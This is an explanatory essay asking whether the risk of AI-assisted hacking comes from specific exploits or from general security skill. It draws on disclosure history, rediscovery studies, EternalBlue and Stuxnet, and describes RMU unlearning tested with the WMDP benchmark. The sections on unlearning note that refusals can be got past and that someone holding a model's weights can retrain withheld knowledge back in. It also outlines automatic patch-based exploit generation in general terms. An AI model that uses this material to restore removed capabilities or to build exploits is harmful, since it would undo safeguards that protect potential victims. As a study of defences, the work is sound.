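# Does the danger of AI-assisted hacking lie in specific exploits or in general security skill?

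## What a cyberattack needs, and what withholding can remove

A cyberattack is an attempt to break into, disrupt or steal from a computer system without its owner's permission. An attacker needs specific items, such as an error in the target's software, code that exploits it, and facts about the victim's network. Someone has to produce those items, which takes general ability in programming, debugging and planning. Security researchers have argued for decades over how much harm comes from letting such items circulate.

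The argument now extends to large language models, AI systems that learn from huge quantities of text and computer code and can write both. Developers decide what goes into that training, so they could try to leave out, or later take out, whatever would help a hacker, but it is hard to choose what to remove. Published attack code is small in volume and fairly well marked, and a model would lose little without it. Programming ability is harder to give up because it is a large part of what customers pay for. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, an expert review, used strong coding ability as its example of something highly valuable in legitimate work that could also serve offensive hacking. Removing published attack code would therefore be effective if the danger comes mostly from that code, but would achieve very little if it comes mostly from programming ability.

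### The steps of an attack

Security specialists usually describe an attack as a chain of stages. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), written at Google DeepMind, uses seven stages borrowed from the defence company Lockheed Martin, while *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses four. The exact boundaries between stages matter less than whether each stage requires *specifics*, meaning the vulnerabilities, exploit code and target details that someone could withhold, or *general security skill*, the ability to produce new ones.

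Suppose a criminal group wants to lock a hospital's records and demand a ransom. It starts by learning which software the hospital runs, which machines face the internet, and whether an employee's password has leaked. These *target details* are purely specific, since nobody can deduce a leaked password from general knowledge. Knowing where to look is a common skill, and anyone can find much of the material through Google or Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. An AI developer can do almost nothing to prevent this step, because the hospital's network layout was probably never in the training data and the group collects it fresh.

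Next the group needs a *vulnerability*, an error in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability*, a reference page from a centre that helps researchers and software makers handle such flaws, lists design decisions and unexpected interactions between systems as causes, along with programming defects. Finding a flaw that nobody has pointed out in advance is called *vulnerability discovery*, and it depends largely on skill. The attacker reads the program, guesses which inputs its programmers failed to expect, and tests the guesses. The difficulty depends a lot on which form of the program the attacker has. *Source code* is the program as people wrote it, with meaningful names. Much commercial software ships only as a *compiled binary*, the instructions a machine runs, with most of those names and much of the structure gone.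 Working out from a binary how the program works is called *reverse engineering*, and it has long been slow work for a small number of specialists.

An attacker's job changes a good deal if the flaw is already known. A *zero-day* is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker, so no fix exists. (The word is also used more loosely; CERT/CC's *Improving Definitions of Common Terms* lists three meanings, one of which includes any flaw that becomes public before a fix is ready.) An *N-day* is a vulnerability that is publicly known and usually fixed, but still present on every machine whose owner has not installed the fix, or *patch*. An attacker can compare the software before and after the patch, see which parts changed, and work out what was wrong. For that reason, *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) calls N-days in some ways more dangerous than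 zero-days. The WannaCry ransomware of 2017 struck 59 days after Microsoft released its fix. So nobody can entirely withhold the details of an N-day, because the patch itself helps attackers find the flaw.

To use a flaw, the group needs an *exploit*, which is code or input that takes advantage of the vulnerability to gain a result, such as running the attacker's own program. The think tank IAPS, in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, compares the exploit to a crowbar. Turning a known flaw into a working exploit is called *exploit development*. The research group Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), warns against treating it as the same thing as finding the flaw, since an attack needs both and a person or model may be much better at one of them. A 2017 study by the policy institute RAND, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, put the median time from a usable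 flaw to a working exploit at 22 days. Li and colleagues note that finding a flaw in a high-value target and writing the exploit can take years. They add that once somebody has packaged the exploit into a ready-made tool, people with far less skill can use it. This makes the question of where the danger lies hard to answer, because an exploit is specific but also lets others use its maker's skill.

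An attacker gets in by delivering the exploit to a hospital server or persuading an employee to open it. This takes fairly little ability if the exploit is already packaged. Some groups log in with a stolen password instead, and then the specific information that matters is a detail about the target.

Moving from the first machine to the ones that hold the records mostly takes skill. Intruders have to map the network, gain wider permissions, avoid monitoring software, and find another route when one is blocked. According to IAPS, human operators can spend days or weeks on one campaign, and much of that effort goes into finding gaps and workable paths. The difficulty of the last step, causing the harm, varies widely. Encrypting files for ransom is routine, while disrupting a power grid takes knowledge of how the grid works.

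Rodriguez and colleagues had ten offensive-security experts at Google estimate what each stage of thirteen major attacks, including WannaCry, would cost a median-skilled colleague to repeat without AI. They called a stage a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of an attack's total cost. Weaponization, where attackers build the exploit and the accompanying malicious program, was a bottleneck in nine of the thirteen attacks and averaged about $206,700. Reconnaissance, the learning step, was a bottleneck in seven and averaged $44,800. Launching the finished exploit came to only $19,300.

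These are rough figures from one company's staff. One case, the SolarWinds espionage operation of 2020, raises the average cost of the final stage from $16,500 to $525,000. Still, the expensive part is making the tools, as Li and colleagues also expected. The estimates assume a competent person doing the work, and a beginner would spend far more or never finish.

### Taking knowledge out of a model

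Developers commonly train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but the dangerous knowledge remains in the model, and anyone who gets past the refusal can obtain it. Removal aims to take that knowledge out of the model, so that getting past the refusal doesn't expose it.

*Data filtering* removes material before a model can learn from it. A language model picks up most of its abilities in *pretraining*, a long first stage in which it learns to predict text, much of it from the web. A developer runs an automatic screen over that text, deletes whatever matches, such as write-ups of exploits, and trains the model on the rest. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, screening data on this scale is expensive, the screen makes mistakes, and the deletions can lower the quality of what remains. The report also found that filtering seems to work better against broad domains of knowledge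 than against narrow behaviours. Filtering controls only what the model learns in the developer's training. A user can still paste a missing document into a conversation, and someone who holds the model's *weights*, the numbers that training sets, can train it on the document.

*Unlearning* works on a model after training, changing it so that it loses chosen knowledge. The developer collects a forget set, text close to the unwanted knowledge, and a retain set of harmless text, then trains the model a little further so as to make a combined penalty small:

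penalty = forget term + α × retain term

In Li and colleagues' version, the forget term shrinks as the model's internal activity on the forget set comes to resemble a novice's. The retain term is small when the model's activity on harmless text stays close to the original model's. The number α sets the weight of the retain term. Researchers then test the model on four-choice questions, where guessing scores 25%. The method succeeds if the model scores near 25% on hazardous questions and its scores on ordinary subjects don't change.

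It is difficult to remove a model's hazardous abilities while keeping its harmless ones. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a pretrained model has it, and favours acting earlier. Unlearning hazardous tasks also tends to damage harmless ones, because the two share vocabulary and lines of reasoning, according to *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026).

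Both methods can attempt *narrow removal*, taking out a small, named body of hazardous knowledge and keeping the rest. Specific exploits look well suited to this because a published exploit has a name, a date and a web address. General security skill looks badly suited, because *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) argues that some capabilities arise from a combination of basic competencies, which leaves no identifiable set of training examples to delete.

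### Two predictions

If the danger lies in specific exploits, an attacker or model without the exploit should fail, still be failing a month later with more time and money, and succeed as soon as it has the exploit again. If the danger lies in general skill, losing the exploit should only slow a capable attacker, who will rebuild it and carry on, so only removing the skill itself would help for long.

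Each view has some merit. Packaged exploits let people who could never have written them carry out attacks, and those people depend on the exploit for nearly everything. But Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, treat independent discovery as one of the factors that decide whether publishing research helps attackers or defenders. The more likely an adversary is to reach a finding alone, the less anyone gains by withholding it. Some AI models of 2026 make independent discovery more likely because they find flaws and write exploits themselves.

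### Regeneration cost

The *regeneration cost* of a withheld item is the amount of resources an attacker or model with a given skill needs to recreate it. Withholding the item protects only against those who lack those resources.

In an invented example, a researcher has written an exploit for a flaw in a hospital records program and keeps it private. A novice would need two years of study to write one, losing $60,000 in wages, and has only $3,000. A state agency with a budget of $5 million can assign an expert for 20 days at $1,000 a day. Half of such attempts fail, so the agency's expected cost for a working exploit is $40,000. Now suppose the novice can rent an AI agent, a model that works through a task by itself with tools. Each run costs c = $50 and produces a working exploit with probability p. The expected cost of an exploit is c/p, and the chance of at least one success on a budget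 B is 1 − (1 − p)^(B/c). The novice's $3,000 buys 60 runs.

| Who tries to recreate the exploit | Expected cost | Budget | Effect of withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice alone | $60,000 | $3,000 | Stops the attack |
| State agency | $40,000 | $5 million | A few weeks' delay |
| Novice with an agent that succeeds in 1 run of 100 | $5,000 | $3,000 | 45% chance of getting the exploit anyway |
| Novice with an agent that succeeds in 1 run of 20 | $1,000 | $3,000 | 95% chance |
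| Novice with an agent stripped of security skill, 1 run of 2,000 | $100,000 | $3,000 | 3% chance |

The novice has no more skill in the last three rows than in the first. The novice is hiring the agent's skill, so the outcome depends on the agent's success rate, and a modest improvement in that rate removes most of the protection. If the exploit is withheld, an attacker has to pay to regenerate it, and removing skill from the agent raises that cost.

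The formula assumes that every run is an independent draw, which favors the attacker. If the agent fails each time because it lacks one idea that the withheld exploit contained, then p is close to zero and even sixty runs will probably fail. Those who think the danger lies in specific exploits have to show that p stays near zero without the withheld item. Those who think it lies in general skill only have to show that p, though small, is large enough for an attacker to succeed by paying for more runs.

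Withholding exploits does little to stop the strongest attackers, who can recreate most of them. In a RAND report on protecting AI model weights, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues sort attackers into five classes. The top class covers state operations with the equivalent of up to 1,000 leading experts, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. Few exploits cost that much to recreate. IAPS expects that states with enough computing power could also have AI systems find flaws in a chosen target's software on demand, which would make a stockpile of known flaws less necessary.

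For novices, by contrast, these estimates can overstate how much withholding an exploit helps. An exploit takes almost no effort to copy, so how hard it would be for a novice to recreate stops mattering once one capable person rebuilds it and gives it away or sells it cheaply. Withholding then protects novices' potential victims only until someone rebuilds the exploit and shares it.

Delay can still be useful, because the details of a flaw lose their value to attackers as systems are patched. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* describes limited disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw withholds technical details, typically to slow exploit development until a fix exists and people have installed it. But the delay has to last longer than patching takes. IAPS cites a survey of organisations that run industrial control systems in which only 15% applied patches monthly or more often,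 so an expert who needs 22 days to build an exploit would still find most of them vulnerable.

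## Keeping flaws and exploits from human attackers, 1990s to 2022

In the early 1990s, people who found software flaws usually reported them privately to the software's maker or to CERT/CC, and said nothing in public until a fix existed. Some came to suspect that makers were using the silence to leave flaws unfixed. In 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a public mailing list that became the main forum for *full disclosure*, the practice of publishing everything about a flaw to everyone at once, often with a small program that demonstrated it.

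### The quarrel over full disclosure

Supporters argued that attackers probably knew about many of the flaws already, so secrecy mostly kept the details from the owners of vulnerable machines. Owners who had them could switch off the faulty feature or check that a fix worked. Supporters also expected public embarrassment to push companies into writing better software. Many owners disagreed. Errata Security's blog post *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008) describes how angry people had been when attackers used published exploits on them before they could patch.

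In October 2001 Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, argued against full disclosure in an essay about what Culp called information anarchy. Culp argued that security researchers had helped the criminals behind that year's worms, programs such as Code Red and Nimda that copy themselves from machine to machine, by publishing detailed accounts of the flaws along with sample code. This is a clear early statement of the view that the danger lies in specifics. However, Code Red appeared about a month after Microsoft released the fix for the flaw it used, so researchers' silence alone would not have kept the flaw hidden.

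There was little evidence on whether disclosing flaws did more good than harm. Rescorla (2004; journal version 2005), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, doubted that it did. Rescorla noted that a flaw nobody has announced causes no intrusions until attackers find it themselves or somebody discloses it, so the value of announcing it depends on how likely attackers are to find it anyway.

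Whether announcing a flaw does less damage than staying silent depends partly on that likelihood, p. Let S be the damage attackers do while only they know about the flaw, and O the damage they do after everyone knows, while owners are still patching. Staying silent leads to average damage of p × (S + O), and announcing leads to damage of O for certain. Announcing is better only when p is greater than O / (S + O). If S and O are equal, p has to be above 50%. If S is three times O, p has to be above 25%.

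Disclosure could still help in the long run if each flaw removed left fewer for attackers to find. Rescorla looked for this effect in records of flaws and did not find a substantial one. The data could not rule out that people kept finding flaws in a given program at the same rate for years. Rescorla also set aside the embarrassment argument, because there was no good evidence that embarrassment worked and some anecdotes suggested it didn't.

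Critics disputed the assumption that someone who finds a flaw and keeps it secret is probably the only one who has found it. Thor Lancelot Simon wrote on a cryptography mailing list that long experience suggested different people tend to find the same bugs. Rescorla replied that this was an open question that too few people had studied. Seifried (2004), on Bugtraq, thought the whole calculation irrelevant, because criminals and their sponsors would look for flaws whatever researchers did. That is true, but it doesn't settle whether they would find the same flaws as researchers.

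Ozment answered with data in 2005. Reports of flaws in the old code of OpenBSD, an operating system, were declining over time, which suggested that finding and fixing flaws does leave fewer of them. In a larger dataset, the decline began later and was slower than Ozment first thought. Ozment also found that just under 8% of Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 credited more than one independent finder, well below 25%, let alone 50%. However, the bulletins could credit only people who reported the flaw in the short time before its fix came out.

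The industry settled on a compromise before the question was answered. Under *coordinated disclosure*, the finder tells the maker privately, allows a limited time for a fix, and then publishes. CERT/CC announced a limit of 45 days in 2000, and Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, adopted 90 days in 2014. The private period addresses Culp's complaint, and the deadline stops the maker from keeping the flaw secret indefinitely. Under this arrangement, the details of a flaw are worth withholding for weeks or months. Coordinated disclosure does not bind people who never intended to report the flaw, including intelligence agencies, which keep some flaws secret for years to use them.

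### How often someone else finds the same flaw

Keeping a flaw secret for years works only if nobody else finds it. When a second party independently finds the same flaw, it is called *rediscovery*. A famous case is Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the encryption library that a large share of websites relied on. It went unnoticed for years until a Google engineer and a Finnish security company found it within days of each other in 2014. In 2017 two studies tried to measure how common rediscovery is and got different answers.

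RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, examined 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016, using records that outsiders almost never see. The records came from a private group of exploit writers, some of whom had worked for governments. Ablon and Bogart searched public sources for the flaws behind the exploits. Other people had found and published 75 of the flaws, usually with a patch, and the group had published eight itself. Another 66 were still not publicly known, and 13 were in products whose makers no longer issued fixes. Programmers had removed 21 by accident while rewriting code, and the status of the remaining 24 was unclear.

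Ablon and Bogart then asked what share of a stockpile of flaws becomes public between clear-outs if its owner regularly removes the publicly known ones. The median share was 5.76% with yearly clear-outs, 0.87% with one every 90 days, and about 40% over the whole fourteen years. An agency deciding whether to keep a flaw would want to know how often a rival state finds the same one, but no such data were available. They used public discoveries as a stand-in and called the assumption behind that weak.

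*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used public records of flaws that people had reported so that they could be fixed. It covered 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android phone system and OpenSSL. A flaw counted as rediscovered if two different parties had reported it. Overall, 12.7% were rediscovered: 10.8% in Chrome, 14.0% in Firefox, 21.9% in Android and 3.5% in OpenSSL. The OpenSSL figure rests on two cases out of 57, and the project's records are so patchy that Heartbleed is not counted as rediscovered.

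These are revised figures. In the first version, from July 2017, 15 to 20% of flaws turned up again within a year, according to The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*. Herr and colleagues then discovered that many duplicates in Chrome's database came from Google's own automatic testing system, or from one person reporting twice. In the July abstract, they had also suggested that rediscovery of flaws held by the US government might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year. They dropped that calculation because nobody outside the government knows how its flaws differ from ordinary ones.

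If the yearly rediscovery rate r stays constant, the chance that a flaw is still secret after n years is (1 − r)^n. At r = 5.7%, the chance after five years is 0.943^5, or about 0.75.

| Yearly rate r | Where the rate comes from | Still unknown after 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | RAND, private exploits | 75% | 56% |
| 10.8% | Herr and colleagues, Chrome | 56% | 32% |
| 12.7% | Herr and colleagues, all four programs | 51% | 26% |
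| 20% | Round figure, close to Android's 21.9% | 33% | 11% |

If an agency keeps a flaw for five years, the chance that someone else finds it is therefore about 25% at RAND's rate of 5.7% a year, and about 49% at Herr and colleagues' overall rate. The risk also grows with the size of the stockpile. With ten flaws at RAND's rate, the chance that someone else finds at least one within a year is about 44%.

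This calculation is less exact than it looks. RAND's own survival curve shows much shorter exploit lives than the first row does, with half of the exploits gone after 5.07 years and an average life of 6.9 years. The difference seems to come largely from what each calculation includes. The yearly rate includes in its pool flaws that disappeared in rewrites and flaws of uncertain status, while the survival curve uses only the 127 exploits that were clearly either still secret or public. Measured that way, RAND's data imply a yearly loss of around 13%, close to Herr and colleagues' overall figure, so the two studies may disagree less than their headline numbers suggest.

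Compounding by the year also fits the data on reported flaws poorly. In both Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries within a year came in the first month. Some flaws might be easy, so several people find them quickly, while the hard ones stay hidden for much longer than the formula predicts. Figures from Bugcrowd, a company that pays people for finding flaws, are consistent with this. People found flaws in its most severe category twice 16.9% of the time, against 28.1% for the next category down. But the pattern might also come from how Herr and colleagues measured rediscovery, since few people report a flaw once a fix is out, and criminals never report theirs. In that case, the true rates would be higher.

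People who look for flaws also learn from one another's discoveries. Researchers told RAND that as soon as one flaw becomes public, others rush to search the same part of the program, and that a hint that a component contains a bug can be enough for an expert to find it. Publishing one flaw can therefore lead others, within a week, to a nearby flaw that had stayed secret for years.

These findings don't show an agency how safe the software is. RAND offered two explanations for its low rate of rediscovery. Flaws may be very hard to find, in which case a withheld flaw is valuable and withholding it protects people. Or there may be so many flaws that two searchers rarely find the same one, in which case an attacker denied one flaw will find another. RAND did not choose between them, but it concluded that a serious attacker can get an affordable zero-day for almost any target. That fits the second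 explanation better and suggests that hiding particular flaws is unlikely to stop such an attacker.

The US government had to decide whether to tell makers about the flaws it held, a decision officials make through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* concluded that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough, officials acting in good faith would seldom vote to share them. Events that spring showed that this reasoning left out a great deal.

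### What a patch gives away

Coordinated disclosure ends with a patch. By 2008, attackers had for years been comparing patched software with the old version by hand to find the flaw. That year, *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*, by Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues, showed that a computer could do part of this work.

The method relies on how programmers usually fix one common type of mistake, in which a program accepts input it should have rejected. Suppose a program reads a number from a file, adds two, and sets aside that much memory. Computers store such numbers in a fixed number of digits, so a very large number plus two can roll over to nearly zero, like the mileage counter in an old car. The program then sets aside too little memory. The natural fix is to check that the sum is larger than the original number. Anyone who spots the new check learns where the mistake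 was and that inputs failing the check will trigger it in the unpatched version.

Brumley and colleagues used an existing tool to compare the two binaries and list the new checks. For each one, their program worked out a formula describing the inputs that would reach the check and fail it. A solver, which is software that searches for values satisfying a formula, then proposed such an input. They ran the old version on that input to see whether it misbehaved, which ruled out changes unrelated to security. The method succeeded on all five Microsoft programs they tried, usually within minutes and once in under 30 seconds. For some of the flaws, they knew of no published exploit.

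They worried that an attacker who got the patch in the first hour and had an exploit minutes later would have most of a day to use it on machines that had not yet updated. Windows Update reached machines gradually, and an earlier study had found that it took about 24 hours for 80% of them to check for a new patch.

Errata Security had some reason to think the paper's title oversold the result. Brumley and colleagues used "exploit" for any input that made a program break a safety rule, including one that only crashed it. Getting from such an input to running the attacker's own program takes many more steps, and they had automated one of them, for some flaws. A patch that gave the data more room without adding a check would have defeated the method. Skilled people still had to do the remaining steps until AI models began to take them on in 2026.

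Still, SANS Internet Storm Center's *The Patch Window is Gone* described human attackers who were already good at working backwards from patches, and a gap between patch and attack that had shrunk to days. For N-days, withholding the write-up and the sample exploit therefore delays attackers who can read a patch somewhat, and delays those who can't for much longer. The best evidence of how much longer comes from 2017.

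### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an exploit that the US National Security Agency (NSA) built for a flaw in Windows file sharing. It let an intruder run programs on another machine over the network without the user clicking on anything. According to the *Washington Post*, the agency used it for more than five years and told Microsoft about the flaw only after learning that somebody had stolen the tool.

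On 14 March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for the Windows flaw that the NSA's EternalBlue exploit used. On 14 April the Shadow Brokers, a group that had been publishing stolen NSA material since the previous summer, put EternalBlue online along with other tools. WannaCry struck on 12 May, encrypting files and demanding a ransom, and used EternalBlue to spread by itself between unpatched machines. Europol counted more than 200,000 victims in 150 countries. In England the National Audit Office found that the attack had disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service trusts, and the health service estimated that hospitals and surgeries cancelled about 19,000 appointments.

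NotPetya followed on 27 June. Its makers had broken into the company behind M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many Ukrainian businesses used, and sent it out as a software update. NotPetya looked like ransomware but offered no real way to get the files back. It spread from Ukraine to multinational firms. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 45,000 computers and estimated its losses at up to $300 million. The White House estimated total damage at more than $10 billion. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea for WannaCry and the Russian military for NotPetya.

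WannaCry is the strongest case for the view that the danger lies in specific exploits. The security company Symantec found that the same group had used an earlier version in a small number of attacks between February and April, before the May outbreak. The two versions were almost identical, except that the earlier one spread using stolen passwords. The group already had its ransomware and whatever skill it possessed, but hardly anyone noticed the attacks. Within a day of releasing a version with the NSA's exploit, it was disrupting hospitals on the other side of the world. This is very close to what the specifics view predicts, which is that attackers fail, or at least go unnoticed, without the exploit and succeed as soon as they have it.

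The group's members were state hackers, not beginners, and nobody outside the group knows whether they could have written something like EternalBlue. But the rest of WannaCry was poor work. It had no reliable way to tell which victims had paid, and it collected something like $140,000. Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher, stopped most of its spread by registering a web address that the program checked before running. People who made those mistakes probably did not have an exploit of the NSA's quality of their own. Ordinary criminals also used EternalBlue. The security firm Proofpoint found that somebody had been using it since at least 2 May to mine cryptocurrency on other people's machines.

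The patch had been public for a month before the leak, and in that month nobody launched an attack like this. That alone proves little, because a month is not much longer than the 22 days RAND's experts typically needed to build an exploit. BlueKeep, a flaw in the remote-desktop feature of older versions of Windows, is a better comparison. Attacks using it could also spread without a click, and when Microsoft fixed it in May 2019, scans found nearly a million exposed machines. Several security companies built exploits within weeks and kept them private. The first public version appeared in September and was unreliable. When criminals used it in November, many of the target machines crashed, and no worm followed. Defenders were more alert after WannaCry, which makes the comparison less clear, but withholding a working exploit for a few months does seem to have prevented a good deal of harm.

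NotPetya is a more mixed case because it also collected passwords from the memory of each machine it entered and used them to log in to others, including machines that had the patch. EternalBlue let it spread where it had no password yet, so one unpatched computer in an office could be enough to expose the rest. Without EternalBlue, it would presumably have spread less, though nobody can say how much. The break-in at M.E.Doc did not involve EternalBlue.

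Herr and Schneier (2017) wrote in *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* that the two attacks showed how criminals and hostile states can also use the unpatched flaws that governments use. The NSA lost EternalBlue to theft, however, which the formula (1 − r)^n does not cover because it only accounts for rediscovery. Herr and colleagues noted that someone else had previously found and used only one of five serious flaws in the leak, and they warned against inferring a general rate from that. A government can also lose a secret exploit by using it. Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese group had been running its own versions of tools linked to the NSA since March 2016, a year before the leak. One possible explanation, Symantec said, was that the group had rebuilt them from network traffic captured during an attack.

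### Stuxnet and the facts about one plant

An exploit for Windows works on any Windows machine with the flaw, but details about a target help only against that target. Stuxnet is the clearest example of an attack that needed such details. Investigators discovered this worm in 2010, and most of them believe that the United States and Israel built it to damage the centrifuges in Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It used four zero-days in Microsoft software, an unusually large number, to get into the plant's computers. Its actions there depended on facts about the plant that general skill could not supply.

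Siemens industrial controllers ran the centrifuges at Natanz. Stuxnet first checked for particular controller models, motor drives from two manufacturers, and an arrangement of equipment that matched the plant's. If it found all of these, it changed the centrifuges' speed while showing the operators normal readings. Its makers must have known how the plant was laid out and how much strain its machines could take. The *New York Times* reported that Israel had tested the worm on centrifuges like Iran's. By the usual estimate, it wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz.

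Symantec counted about 100,000 computers infected with Stuxnet by September 2010, roughly 60% of them in Iran. Nearly all were physically undamaged because they were not connected to the plant at Natanz. Anyone could download Stuxnet and study it. Criminals quickly adopted its exploit for a flaw in how Windows displayed shortcut icons, and were still using it years later. The part written for Natanz was of no direct use against other targets. Other attackers could learn from it that such an attack was possible and roughly how it was done, but they would still have had to research a new target and rebuild most of the sabotage.

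The effect of withholding a specific piece of information depends on how many potential victims it affects. Withholding an exploit for widely used software protects many people at once. A plant's layout matters only to that plant, and its owner has to guard it.

### People and organisation

Max Smeets, who studies cyber conflict, made the case for skill in *No Shortcuts* (2022), a book on why states struggle to build military cyber forces. Smeets divides that capability into people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and organisation, and ranks people first, although exploits, especially zero-days, get most of the public attention. A state needs developers and operators, but also analysts who understand the target, linguists who can read what the operators find, testers, administrators, and lawyers to approve the operation. It also needs servers that can't be traced back to it and managers who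 can keep the work going for months. A state can't get these things from a leak and needs years to build them.

Exploits matter less in this account because intruders have so many ways in, such as an N-day that the target never patched, a stolen password, or an email that persuades someone to open a file. Rob Joyce, then head of the NSA's hacking unit, told a conference in 2016 that persistence and focus would get intruders into large corporate networks without zero-days.

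The December 2015 attack on Ukraine's electricity supply fits Smeets's argument well. Hackers cut off around 225,000 customers by taking over the control systems of three regional power companies. They had got in months earlier through infected Office documents sent by email, then collected the passwords that staff used for remote access. A report by the SANS Institute and an information-sharing body for the North American electricity industry found no sign that they had needed a zero-day, and judged that their greatest strength was the patient reconnaissance that let them strike several sites at once. Withholding every unpublished exploit would not have stopped them. Keeping staff passwords and the layout of the control systems secret might have, but only the companies could protect those details.

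The best objection is that Smeets explains a particular kind of hacking, in which a state wants to choose the effect, the target and the time. Much of the damage in 2017 came from attacks of a different kind. WannaCry's makers had little control over where it spread and were too poorly organised to collect the ransoms properly, but hospitals still lost their files. Poor organisation reduced the attackers' gains far more than the victims' losses. Someone who only wants to cause harm, or doesn't mind causing it, can do without most of what Smeets lists if they have a good ready-made exploit.

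A state can also buy the capability it lacks. NSO Group, an Israeli company, sold governments Pegasus, a system for breaking into phones, and some of its customers could hardly have built one themselves. Smeets's defenders can fairly reply that those customers were paying for people as well as code. Apple and Google kept fixing the flaws that Pegasus used, so it worked only as long as NSO's staff kept finding new ones. A stolen exploit comes without that staff. The people who used the stolen EternalBlue got no replacement from the NSA's developers, and it could not enter machines that had the March 2017 patch. Years later, enough machines were still unpatched for criminals to go on using it.

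## Unlearning hacking knowledge in language models, 2024 to 2026

A language model is more like NSO's staff than a stolen exploit, because its users can keep asking it for new work. Researchers who want to make models less useful to hackers therefore have to decide which part of what a model has learned to remove, and then show that it is gone. Much of this work has relied on one test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, which Li and colleagues published in March 2024. It has 3,668 four-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and cost more than $200,000 to write. The cybersecurity part, WMDP-Cyber, has 1,987 of the questions.

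### What the questions cover

Li and colleagues sorted knowledge into three levels of hazard and wrote questions about the middle one, to avoid publishing questions that would teach hacking. In cybersecurity, the lowest level contains facts such as "ransomware is a type of malware", the middle level includes reverse engineering, and the highest contains the ability to attack a power grid. They reasoned that dangerous abilities build on mid-level knowledge, so a model that loses it should lose much of the dangerous ability too. In biology, the middle level is expert virology, and the highest includes a recipe for smallpox.

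Reverse engineering is part of general security skill, and defenders use it to analyze malicious programs. The cybersecurity test therefore targeted something closer to general skill than to specific exploits from the start.

Academics and consultants worked out how a model might help an attacker at each of four stages and wrote questions based on this. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. Weaponization and vulnerability discovery, a stage where Li and colleagues thought models might help a lot, accounts for 1,242 questions. Many of these give the model a fragment of a program or of captured network traffic to interpret, others are about the uses of well-known security tools, and a few involve writing a very simple exploit. Another 272 questions cover launching an exploit, 271 cover background knowledge, 182 cover what an intruder does once inside, and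 20 cover reconnaissance.

### How RMU works

Li and colleagues' unlearning method is called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). A language model reads text as *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer represents each token as a long list of numbers, its *activations*, which the next layer uses. RMU corrupts the activations for hazardous text and leaves those for other text alone.

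It starts by keeping an untouched copy of the model for comparison. It then picks one of the earlier layers and draws a random list of numbers u, scaled to length 1, which stays the same throughout. Next it feeds the model hazardous and harmless passages by turns and adjusts the weights of three neighbouring layers to make the forget term plus α times the retain term small, where:

forget term = average over hazardous tokens t of ‖M_new(t) − c·u‖²

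retain term = average over harmless tokens t of ‖M_new(t) − M_old(t)‖²

M_new(t) is the activations of token t in the model under training, and M_old(t) is those in the untouched copy. ‖…‖² is the squared distance between two lists of numbers, which is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers. The forget term pulls the activations of hazardous text towards the meaningless target c·u, where c sets the target's size.

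Suppose a layer used only two numbers per token, with u = (0.6, 0.8). Li and colleagues set c to 6.5 and α to 1,200 for the smallest model they treated, so the target is cu = (3.9, 5.2). A hazardous token at (1, −2) adds 2.9² + 7.2², or about 60, to the loss. A harmless token that drifts from (2, 1) to (2, 1.5) adds 1,200 × 0.5², or 300. With these settings, training mostly avoids changes that disturb harmless text, even if they would help with forgetting.

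The first release steered the model's activations on hazardous text towards a novice's. Li and colleagues then found that the direction hardly mattered, because the method worked by making those activations abnormally large, which later layers struggled to process. RMU therefore uses a random direction.

The passages used in training determine what the model forgets. For cybersecurity, Li and colleagues searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for terms such as "fuzzing", which means feeding a program odd inputs until one breaks it. Another language model scored each passage from 0 to 10 for practical hacking detail, and the researchers kept those that scored 9 or more. The harmless passages came from Wikipedia. The researchers also collected harmless text on subjects like databases and operating systems, but left it out because RMU worked better when the harmful and harmless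 text had little in common. The training therefore included no text chosen to preserve ordinary security knowledge.

### Scores before and after

Li and colleagues applied RMU to three models with published weights, removing biology and cybersecurity knowledge together. They measured side effects with MMLU, a four-choice exam covering many academic subjects. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after RMU. Guessing scores 25%.

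| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Cyber | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
| WMDP biology | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| MMLU college computer science | 50 → 49 | 63 → 57 | 64 → 67 |
| MMLU computer security | 65 → 45 | 84 → 46 | 80 → 58 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |

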